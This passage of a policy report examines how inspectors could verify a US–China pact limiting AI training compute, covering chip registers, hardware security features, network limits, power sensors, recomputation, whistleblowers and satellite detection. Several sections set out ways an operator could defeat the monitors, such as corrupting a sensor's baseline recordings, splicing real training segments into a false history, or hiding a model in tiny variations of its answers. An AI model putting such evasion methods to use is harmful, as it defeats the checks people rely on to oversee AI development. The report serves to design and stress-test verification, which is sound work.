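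Each side could also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the reply must come from within 500 km of the server. The survey expects this method to be ready in two to four years. It would fail if someone extracted the key, because another computer could then answer in the chip's place.

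### Security features inside the chips

Even with a perfect count, inspectors wouldn't know what the chips were computing. The most direct evidence would come from the chips themselves. A chip with a feature called secure boot starts only if its basic software carries an approved digital signature. The two governments could require that software to record every job. When the operator loaded a training run, the software would check which code and data the run used, then sign a certificate for the finished model. The operator might delete a certificate it wanted to hide, so the chip would also keep a counter that nobody could turn back. If the counter read 500 but the operator handed over only 499 certificates, the inspectors would know one was missing.

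A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets a chip run a test that both sides have approved, while hiding the model from the tester and the test questions from the model's owner. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

These features would fail if someone broke the chip's security, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes their security record as mixed at best. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such technologies. A government with billions of dollars and physical possession of the chips would be a much stronger attacker than a student. Engineers usually can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s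 would cost about $120 billion.

MIRI's survey gives Confidential Computing a medium rating and estimates that it will take one to four years. Any method that depends on new chips faces a further delay, because those chips take more than a year after production starts to make up most of the stock.

### Taps and limits on the network

Thousands of chips can train one model only if they constantly exchange data, so a large secret job would show up in the traffic between them. A network tap copies a sample of that traffic, and inspectors check whether the commands and data match the job the operator declared.

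Taps are easier to install on links between servers than on links between individual chips, but they reveal less of the work there. Links between chips carry terabytes a second, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second. Even at that rate, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it could store only samples. Encryption would make the samples unreadable unless the operator shared the keys. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proving from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

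A more ambitious design, FlexHEG, would put a small secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could log the chip's work or control which other chips it communicates with. MIRI's survey gives this design a medium rating and a timeline of two to five years. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, so those chips might not need replacing.

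The survey rates simply slowing parts of the network as more promising. Inspectors would divide the data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. A pod could still run a finished model for customers, because text takes up little space. If each chip produced 2,000 short pieces of text a second, at about 200 bytes each, the pod would need to send only about 50 megabytes a second.

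Training across pods would be far harder at that speed, because the pods would have to share updates to the model after each step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one update might be 200 gigabytes and take more than an hour to send. Sending the updates for a run of 100,000 steps would take over 12 years. A single pod would need about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP.

By the survey's estimate, inspectors could set up these limits in less than a year with existing equipment. They could check them with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. New training methods may weaken the limits. If a new method required pods to share updates only once every 500 steps, all the sharing in the example would take nine days. The limits would also slow permitted work on images and video, which need more bandwidth than text.

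### Measuring the chips from outside

Sensors could measure the chips' electric current without touching the operator's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Software learned the patterns of permitted work, which was either running a finished model or sitting idle, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When short bursts of training alternated with permitted work, it detected all 188 bursts, usually within about three seconds.

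Two other tests from 2026, which Kimpson summarises, also used software that had learned from examples of training. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from the electrical current with 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% with readings from the chips themselves. Both methods did worse against some disguises that were not among those examples, and Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43% against one of them. Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate fell to between 48% and 88%, but a second check brought it back to at least 98%.

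These results are encouraging, but Kimpson tested a single chip with a very small model, and the operator didn't adapt its disguises to the monitor. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. A large training run should trigger alarms on many chips at once, so inspectors would have to look for that pattern.

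An operator could also corrupt the recordings that teach the monitor what is normal. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed every instance of one kind of hidden training, with no sign of a fault. It still caught ordinary training, so testing it with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would therefore need to see the code that was running when they made the recordings.

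Sensors also support compute accounting, which compares the work the operator declares with the time its chips were running. Over 30 days, 20,000 chips have 14.4 million chip-hours. The number that the declared work explains is

declared FLOP ÷ (a chip's maximum FLOP per hour × the efficiency achieved).

An H100 can do about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. Suppose the operator declares 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which accounts for all its chip-hours if the inspectors assume 40% efficiency. If its engineers achieved 50%, the operator would have 2.9 million chip-hours to spare, enough for a secret run of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit in MIRI's draft. But if the inspectors assumed 50%, an honest operator that managed only 40% could account for just 80% of its chip-hours and would come under suspicion.

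Better estimates of efficiency would narrow this gap. Inspectors could also try to work out the number of operations from power use, but the power used per operation depends on the type of job, the temperature and the chip's speed. MIRI's survey rates the sensors as highly feasible within one to three years. It gives compute accounting a medium rating.

### Recomputing part of a training run

Compute accounting works only if the declared jobs are real. To prove that a permitted training run took place, the operator would record the run's code, data and settings, and save copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick random pairs of consecutive copies, repeat the training between them on a secure cluster, and check whether they got nearly the same result. For a job that serves customers, they would rerun a random sample of requests.

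If the operator has faked 50 of the record's 1,000 segments, recomputing 60 segments chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one fake. This would use 6% of the original compute.

An operator might join real segments from different training runs into one false history. Only the joins would be wrong, so random checks would probably miss them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends adding tests that need little computation and cover every segment, such as checks for sudden jumps in the model's numbers. Inspectors could also require a random starting point and a random order for the data, which would make it harder to construct a false history in advance. But some training uses data that the model produces along the way, and inspectors can't set the order of that data beforehand.

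An operator might also declare the same job twice, or pad a program with calculations without running them, and use the time saved for secret work. Inspectors would have to search for duplicates and examine the code. Honest runs of the same job can give slightly different results because chips round numbers in different ways. The check has to allow for this without letting a forger exploit it.

MIRI's survey gives recomputation a medium rating and estimates that it would take one to five years, mainly because the two sides would first have to build a cluster they both trust. The operator could start keeping the records immediately.

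### Staff and spies

A large violation takes many people, and any of them might reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for an early version of Gemini. These counts probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres.

Under a whistleblower programme, the host government would have to let staff speak privately with the inspectors. Email and phone calls wouldn't be safe, because the government could monitor them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that all relevant employees regularly visit a building that the inspectors control. If all visits were the same length, the host couldn't tell who had reported something. The inspectors could show an engineer parts of the operator's declaration and ask whether they matched what the engineer had seen.

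Paying whistleblowers might encourage them to report violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes an American case in which three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. The bank paid $415 million and the whistleblowers received $83 million. But they did not have to accuse their own government. An engineer who exposed a secret state project could face prison, so the agreement would have to make such reports legal and probably offer asylum.

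Inspectors can interview staff, who may reveal a violation by accident. If ten engineers describe the same month's work differently, inspectors know where to look next. Interviews could start within a year, but a government could limit a secret project to a small, loyal group under close watch. If AI did more of the engineering, even fewer people would know about the project.

Intelligence agencies can look for the same evidence without the host's permission, by recruiting employees or breaking into computers. A government can do this before there is a pact, but it may be unable to show anyone else what it finds without exposing its source. Better security for AI models would also make this kind of spying harder.

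### Protecting models, customers and military work

Inspectors need the code, the data and the model to recompute a training run. According to MIRI's survey, these could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a secure cluster that both sides would guard. American inspectors would supply and run the computers in an inner room. Chinese guards would control the outer room, block radio signals and search everyone who left. The Chinese operator's files would go in, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. One such answer contains a single bit, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so even a million answers would reveal almost nothing about the model's contents.

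This works best when the result is a pass. After a fail, the inspectors would want to know why, the operator would want to show that the test was wrong, and each further question would reveal a little more. Human inspectors could investigate in isolation, with strict limits on what they could report. AI inspectors could do the same and then have their memories erased, but both governments would have to trust the AI.

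Inspectors can rerun a sample of customers' requests only if the operator has stored them, so the stored requests need protection as well. The operator could keep them encrypted on its own premises and send only the sampled ones to the secure cluster. Companies and foreign governments might still move their work to a country without such inspections.

Military work is the hardest case, because an army could refuse to put its code into any shared cluster, however secure. Inspectors could still count the chips, limit the connections between pods and measure the current without regularly reading the code. They would learn roughly when the chips were busy, but not what they were working on. If the pact exempted military data centres from even these checks, a government could cheat simply by moving a banned training run into one.

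### Whose equipment would they trust?

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off switches, and the regulator didn't publish evidence of any. Beijing was objecting to a feature very similar to the remote location check that inspectors would want under a pact.

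Washington, in turn, would worry that if Huawei designed both a chip and the software that certified its work, Beijing could order the company to build in an exception. Recomputation would have the same problem, because American inspectors rerunning a job from a Huawei cluster would need either Huawei chips or code converted for chips they trusted. They could also simulate the Huawei chip on other hardware, but that might take 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

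The host fears that a monitoring device will be used to spy on the data centre or sabotage it, while the inspectors fear that the host will tamper with the device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both countries use the same simple device, with an open design that experts from each side have examined. Each side could watch the devices being made and take apart a random sample. After installation, the inspectors would remove some at random to check for tampering.

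Taking apart a random sample of monitors works well against widespread tampering. If 1% of them contained a hidden transmitter, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of exposing one. But a spy may need only one transmitter, which the sample would probably miss. The host would therefore also cut the monitors off from the internet and let the inspectors read them only on site, under supervision. Taking monitors apart wouldn't reveal a mistake in the shared design, because it would show only that they matched the plans. To find such mistakes, each country would need its best hackers to attack the design before anyone installed it.

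These methods suit a simple sensor much better than an AI chip, which can have up to 100 layers and parts a few nanometres across. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), which concluded that no single test can rule out sabotage by a highly capable adversary. An attacker could, for example, alter the chemistry of a few transistors or swap one piece of silicon inside the package.

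Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a device that contains no processor both sides have to trust. It would sit where the data centre connects to the outside world:

1. The device removes places where the operator could hide a message, such as unused fields in the data and the exact timing of each packet. Where it needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can choose them.
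2. It computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original.
3. It sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A passive splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, gives the operator a copy of that signal. The operator can then confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random. The operator has to send the original data to a secure cluster, which checks that it matches and that the declared work produced it.

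If the operator had misreported one record in every thousand, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret job out of the data centre, but it wouldn't prevent the job. An operator could also hide information in tiny variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. At the same rate per chip, the 20,000-chip data centre would need about 23 days. Recomputing the answers more exactly could reduce the leak. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they haven't yet tested one in hardware.

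### How soon could inspections start?

| Layer | MIRI's rating and time to deploy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Medium, 1–4 years for Confidential Computing | About $120 billion if operators had to replace 4 million H100s |
| Network taps | Medium, 2–5 years for FlexHEG | Up to one device per chip, and redesigned links for the strongest version |
| External sensors | High, 1–3 years for the sensors; medium, 1–5 years for recomputation | Up to one sensor per chip, plus secure clusters |
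| Whistleblowers | High, under 1 year | Relatively low: rewards, protection and secure offices |
| Interviews | High, under 1 year | Relatively low: mostly inspectors' time |
| National intelligence | High, under 1 year | Mostly agencies that already exist |

MIRI published these estimates in November 2024. The technical layers are still at the stage of designs and laboratory tests, partly because they have received little funding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, with a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related work. The chips in the example data centre would cost at least 40 times as much as all this funding combined.

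One recommendation is to build prototype monitors, have the best available experts attack them, and only then mass-produce them. Skipping the expert attacks would save time but could leave both countries with millions of monitors that one of them knew how to fool. The strictest audits would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Such audits are not yet feasible, according to Brundage and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

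If the two governments signed a pact soon, inspectors would have to begin with a chip register, chip counts, cameras, interviews and limits on the network. These measures should make a 20,000-chip training run at a declared site difficult to hide. They would work less well against a small group that used one pod for months, or against a new method of training across slow connections.

If doubts remained, inspectors could ask for the chips to be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort for a declared site, because one switch can cut the power to a whole building and inspectors can easily confirm that it stays off. But $600 million worth of chips would then stand idle, and hospitals or businesses might lose services that depended on them. The operator would therefore have a strong reason to accept closer monitoring instead. A government might accept a shutdown of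 a few suspicious buildings, but hardly of most of its data centres.

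## Could a hidden data centre or research programme be found?

A government that meant to break the pact would probably avoid declared sites, where inspectors count and monitor the chips. It could use a hidden data centre, or a research group that needs very few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. As the compute needed for a violation falls, they expect finding undeclared chips to become impossible before the other two tasks do.

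### New chips

Chips that haven't been made yet are the easiest to account for. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and does most of the packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that kind of memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 factories needed to produce AI chips. Inspectors could compare the parts entering these factories with the finished chips leaving them, then follow each chip through testing and packaging to a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. The pact could require any factory that refused to admit inspectors to stop production.

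The register would have to record chips as they leave the factory, because many are always in transit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* generally counts a chip when its maker delivers it, often to a company that assembles servers, and the chip may not run in a data centre until weeks or months later. The world's stock tripled in 2025, growing by almost 10% a month. With a stock of 20.2 million H100s, a one-month delay would leave nearly 2 million in warehouses, in assembly plants or on the road.

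Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. Epoch AI found that by early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated performance. This happened because official Nvidia exports paused after Washington tightened its controls on the H20. Outsiders can estimate Nvidia's sales from its accounts, but two estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 differed by a factor of four. As China makes more of its own chips, a count based on foreign sales will cover less of its computing power.

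### Chips already sold

No complete record exists of the chips that China already has. ChinaTalk added up the likely sources, counted in H100s:

| Source of China's compute | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
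| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

If American inspectors use the central estimates, which put about 1.82 million chips inside China, and China declares 1.72 million, the 5.5% gap amounts to 100,000 H100s. That is enough for the hidden cluster in the earlier examples. The gap could also be an error in the estimates, since the range for Chinese-made chips alone is more than five times as wide. Some chips will also have burned out, which ChinaTalk's count doesn't allow for. Inspectors would need to see failed chips before striking them off the register.

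Chinese inspectors would face the same problem in the United States on a larger scale. If 72% of the world's 20.2 million H100s are there, the country has about 14.5 million. A 1% error would be about 145,000 chips.

ChinaTalk's other estimate, which works backwards from the computing that China's AI models need, can help to check the total. It depends heavily on the share of China's chips that are working at any moment, which ChinaTalk puts at 20%, within a range of 10% to 30%. Changing that share by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100s. The two methods agree on the rough size of the stock, but neither is precise enough to reveal 100,000 missing H100s.

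Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on court cases and press investigations to find reports of almost 300,000 smuggled H100s by the end of 2025. Nobody knows what share of smuggling has come to light, so Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, with 25% as its middle estimate. Taken at face value, 300,000 known chips would mean a total of 375,000 if 80% had surfaced and 3 million if only 10% had. Epoch AI then allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and combines the result with evidence on Chinese dealers to estimate a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

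The largest case also took a long time to become public. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. They allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, but they announced the charges only in March 2026. Officials had put some shipments on hold before then, so the government knew something before the public did. After the announcement, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100s.

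Chinese companies also use chips that never enter China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, from a Japanese cloud company for $1.2 billion. Such rentals were legal when Carnegie wrote, before Washington tightened its rules in November, and many contracts run for five to seven years. Alibaba's and ByteDance's experience suggests that distant chips are suitable for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it. A pact would therefore have to make cloud companies, including those in countries that hadn't signed it, identify their customers.

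### Satellites and electricity

Each side could also look for the buildings using national technical means, its own remote ways of checking such as satellites and signals intelligence. It doesn't need its rival's permission to use them. An AI pact could allow each side to use these means and forbid the other to interfere, as nuclear treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START did.

According to MIRI's survey, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A site that size is hard to miss unless someone tries to hide it. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* examines an American site with 133 megawatts of computers, equal to 151,000 H100s. Satellite images of two of its buildings show cars parked at the entrances and coloured streaks where the cooling fans are turning, which is strong evidence that both buildings are in use. Heat can reveal activity at night too. The British satellite company SatVu, quoted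 by DataCentreNews UK, says its thermal images show detail down to 3.5 metres and that a future fleet could photograph a site up to 20 times a day.

Smaller sites have fewer distinctive features. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the evidence weakens:

| Size in H100s | Power draw | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
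| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled machines like those at hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres. Just 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a satellite analyst would notice one on a building that small. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software written by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small sample, but the result fits the change in cooling equipment.

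The number of places to check also rises quickly. At the IAEA's rate of about 2,900 inspections a year, inspectors could visit 1,325 sites in under six months. Visiting 30,000 sites would take more than ten years, and those are only the known data centres. Millions of American businesses use about as much electricity as 100 H100s.

Electricity records might not distinguish a hidden data centre from other industrial sites. MIRI's survey calculates that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A data centre uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, and a utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation, which a hostile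 government could forbid.

More efficient chips will make large clusters less conspicuous because they will need less power. MIRI's survey puts the improvement in computing per watt at 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a cluster as powerful as 100,000 H100s would need 81 megawatts after one year and 10 after about five and a half. These gains would matter less if inspectors track new chips from the factory, because a hidden site would have to keep using older, less efficient ones.

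### How much can outsiders find?

Epoch AI has used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate the sites that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It has also matched 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. So for most chips, the owner is public but the location isn't. A pact would start by requiring those owners to declare where their chips are, which would leave far fewer to search for.

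The 15% figure doesn't measure what governments could find, because Epoch AI is a small research group that uses public sources and looks only for large sites, whereas governments have spies and better satellites. Epoch AI's coverage has also grown. By late November 2026, it listed 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computers. The five with the most computing power held the equivalent of 4.9 million H100 chips.

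Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI couldn't match to a named company, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Smuggling makes the limit less certain, because a chip that Epoch AI matched to one company may since have gone to another, and it estimates that up to 1.6 million chips have been smuggled. But a million missing chips would be less dangerous spread across many places than gathered in one, and much of the known smuggling is in small lots. Reporters for The New York Times heard of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and of one for 2,000.

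Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody hides them. They can't rule out a secret government site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal. They base the lower figure on a single public analysis and say that the effect of deliberate concealment needs much more study. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better, but they don't publish what they can see. A negotiator relying on public evidence could therefore promise to find most large sites, but not all of them.

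### Purchases and people

A hidden site still needs money, equipment and staff. A hundred thousand H100 chips cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. They also need specialised equipment for power, cooling and networking, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking suppliers' records as well as chip sales. Wasil and colleagues propose that customs officials could compare a region's imports with the needs of its declared sites. Banks could report unusual payments. In the early 2010s, one American bank's report of suspicious transactions exposed an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized more than $100 million.

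Several methods that are each unreliable can together make a hidden site likely to be found. Suppose satellites have a 60% chance of revealing a site within a year, purchase records 40% and insiders 30%. If these chances are independent, the site has only a 17% chance of escaping all three (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7). They wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that took great care to hide a site would lower all three chances at once.

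Insiders are especially valuable because they can reveal what a building is for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A pact could copy the scheme and extend any offer of asylum to an informant's family. Rewards would be less effective for finding small projects because fewer employees could report them.

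A tip also has to lead to an inspection. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. The US and China might be just as reluctant to use such a power under an AI pact, because a failed search would embarrass the accuser and might expose its source.

### Research that needs few chips

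A secret research programme could be much smaller than a secret data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s cost about $240,000 and would do that much computation in under four days at 40% efficiency.

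MIRI's draft treaty would restrict such research, but clusters and training runs this small fall below its reporting limits. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world.

Developers report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and some of the most important methods help much more at large scale. A secret research group would therefore eventually want a large cluster to confirm its results. If most large clusters are in declared sites, inspectors there could review the code of each training run for methods that nobody has published or reported. These reviews wouldn't stop a group that had a large hidden cluster, so finding hidden research depends partly on finding hidden chips.

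Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support limits on research:

| Target | Number of methods | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants | A small project leaves little evidence |
| Declared companies and laboratories | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans | Covers only organisations that inspectors know about |
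| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, checks on how people use AI models | Covers only registered chips |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development or release of AI that can do AI research | Doesn't reveal a violation |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research, but the inspectors would have to confirm that the system had received all the code and that nobody could trick it. Requiring researchers to register projects in advance would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make it harder for anyone caught doing unregistered research to call it a mistake.

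Other methods are weak. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take lie detector tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. Scher would use them at most as a reason to investigate further. A signed statement from five or more employees that their company does no forbidden research is easy to collect but would be no use against a highly competent violator.

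Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to work best against secret projects, and automated checks for declared organisations. Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research. A government could also use the monitoring of researchers for political repression.

The small number of experts makes a secret research programme easier to detect. Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. This advantage will shrink as AI does more of the research. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but it will need only chips once AI can do the experts' work.

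### Why a fixed limit loses force

As training methods improve, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller sites. Suppose training a dangerous model now takes 100,000 H100s for a fixed number of days. The number of chips needed falls to *N* after

ln(100,000/*N*) / ln(*r*) years,

where *r* is the yearly reduction factor, between 3 and 60 in the estimates that Barnett cites. At *r* = 3, the number reaches 10,000 in 2.1 years. Satellites would then no longer reliably find the site, even if nobody hid it. At *r* = 60, this takes about seven months.

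Limits on research would slow the decline. Scher's informal guess is that making frontier research illegal would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a cut to 10% would make each stage take ten times as long:

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Until 1,000 | Until 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
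| 3-fold, no limits on research | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 60-fold, no limits on research | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |
| 3-fold, research cut to 10% | 21 years | 42 years | 63 years |
| 60-fold, research cut to 10% | 5.6 years | 11 years | 17 years |

Even limits that stop only some research could therefore make a pact last much longer. But Scher calls the guess speculative, and a law that frightens companies and investors might have little effect on a secret government project. AI that can do research would weaken the limits further, because a few people with enough chips could do the work of many.

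A violator might also combine several small clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the institute's draft treaty didn't deal adequately with this threat. Barnett suggests limiting the amount of memory in unregistered clusters, or lowering the size threshold for registration. A lower threshold would bring many more owners under inspection, making monitoring more expensive and intrusive.

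### How long governments have

Barnett's *The Closing Window* asks which changes could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI later, and whether they could reverse them:

| Change | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| More efficient training methods, or a new kind of AI that needs far less compute | Almost impossible |
| Training or release of a model that could cause a catastrophe, or build one that could | Almost impossible |
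| Chips or chip factories spread too widely to track | Difficult |
| Society comes to depend on advancing AI | Difficult |
| States refuse inspections, or violators defeat the monitors on chips | Possible |

A government can reverse a decision about admitting inspectors, but it can't make researchers forget a method or prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. The order in which governments act therefore matters. A compute limit can last if they limit research before methods that need less compute appear. If they wait, they may have to monitor much smaller clusters. Compute limits would stop working altogether if one ordinary graphics card became enough to train a dangerous model.

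Barnett gives no date for the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell in advance what a new model will be able to do, so governments might recognise that point only after passing it. Barnett's one rough figure is that restraint lasting more than "a few months" would probably need some limits on research. The paper therefore recommends taking relatively low-cost steps now: locating existing chips, building location checks into new ones, requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities, and exchanging information with China about large data centres.

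This is a good argument for cheap preparations such as a chip register, which would be useful even if the danger turned out to be distant. It is weaker for a halt that requires large sacrifices, because without a date a government can't weigh acting this year against waiting. Some of the recommendations also conflict with other aims. Barnett would allow sales of chipmaking machines only to countries likely to accept inspections, but American controls have already led China to rely more on its own chips, which are harder for outsiders to count. Encouraging small users to rent chips instead of buying them would keep the chips in a few large buildings, but it would also make it more important to know who the customers are.

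### Openness in the two countries

Outsiders can learn much more about American data centres than Chinese ones. Epoch AI's list includes 15 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Its researchers work from satellite images, local building permits and permits for gas turbines, according to TechSpot. They put the construction cost of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at an estimated $18 billion. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI compute it tracked worldwide at the end of 2025, so Chinese inspectors could begin with the records of those five companies.

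China publishes some of the same information. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, tracked a state-directed programme with a target of 105 exaFLOPS of AI compute in 2025 (one exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second). A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put the total at 1,590 exaFLOPS by the end of that year. If officials measured it in the usual way, this would equal about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.82 million for chips inside China.

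Official paperwork has also revealed projects that Beijing might have preferred to keep quiet. Bloomberg reviewed investment documents, tenders and filings for 39 planned data centres, mostly in western China, that would use 115,000 Nvidia chips restricted by American export rules. According to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, one county in Xinjiang was to have 80,500 of the chips. The documents don't show whether the chips arrived. The Chinese government could also stop publishing such documents if a pact gave it a reason to, whereas an American president has much less control over county permits, company accounts and the press.

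Large sites would be visible from space in either country. The difference in openness between the two countries matters more for small sites and research groups, since the best evidence about them comes from people. A Chinese engineer would take a greater risk by talking to a reporter or a foreign inspector than an American engineer would by exposing an illegal company project. But an American who told Chinese inspectors about a classified government programme could also face a long prison sentence.

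Beijing could also learn about such a programme through spying. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from the Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime effort to build nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of AI security, said a similar project for AI would need the study's highest security level to keep out an adversary like China. At that level, the project would have to withstand spying organisations with more than 1,000 staff.

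The United States' greater openness complicates negotiations. If both countries accepted the same inspections, Washington would reveal less new information than Beijing, because so much about American data centres is already public. Beijing could reasonably see this as an unequal exchange. Without inspections, though, the United States would know less than China about whether China was complying. Military sites would be a problem for both countries. Barnett points out that a state may refuse to let inspectors into classified research programmes even if they all follow the rules, and its rival would then have no way to confirm that they do.

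## What could the complying side do after finding a violation?

Finding a hidden site doesn't by itself protect the side that kept its word. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in his 1961 essay "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question*, quotes its central warning that even near-certain detection won't deter a state that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". For an AI pact to protect the complying side, that side's leaders would have to find the evidence convincing, be willing to act on it, and be able to undo the violator's gain.

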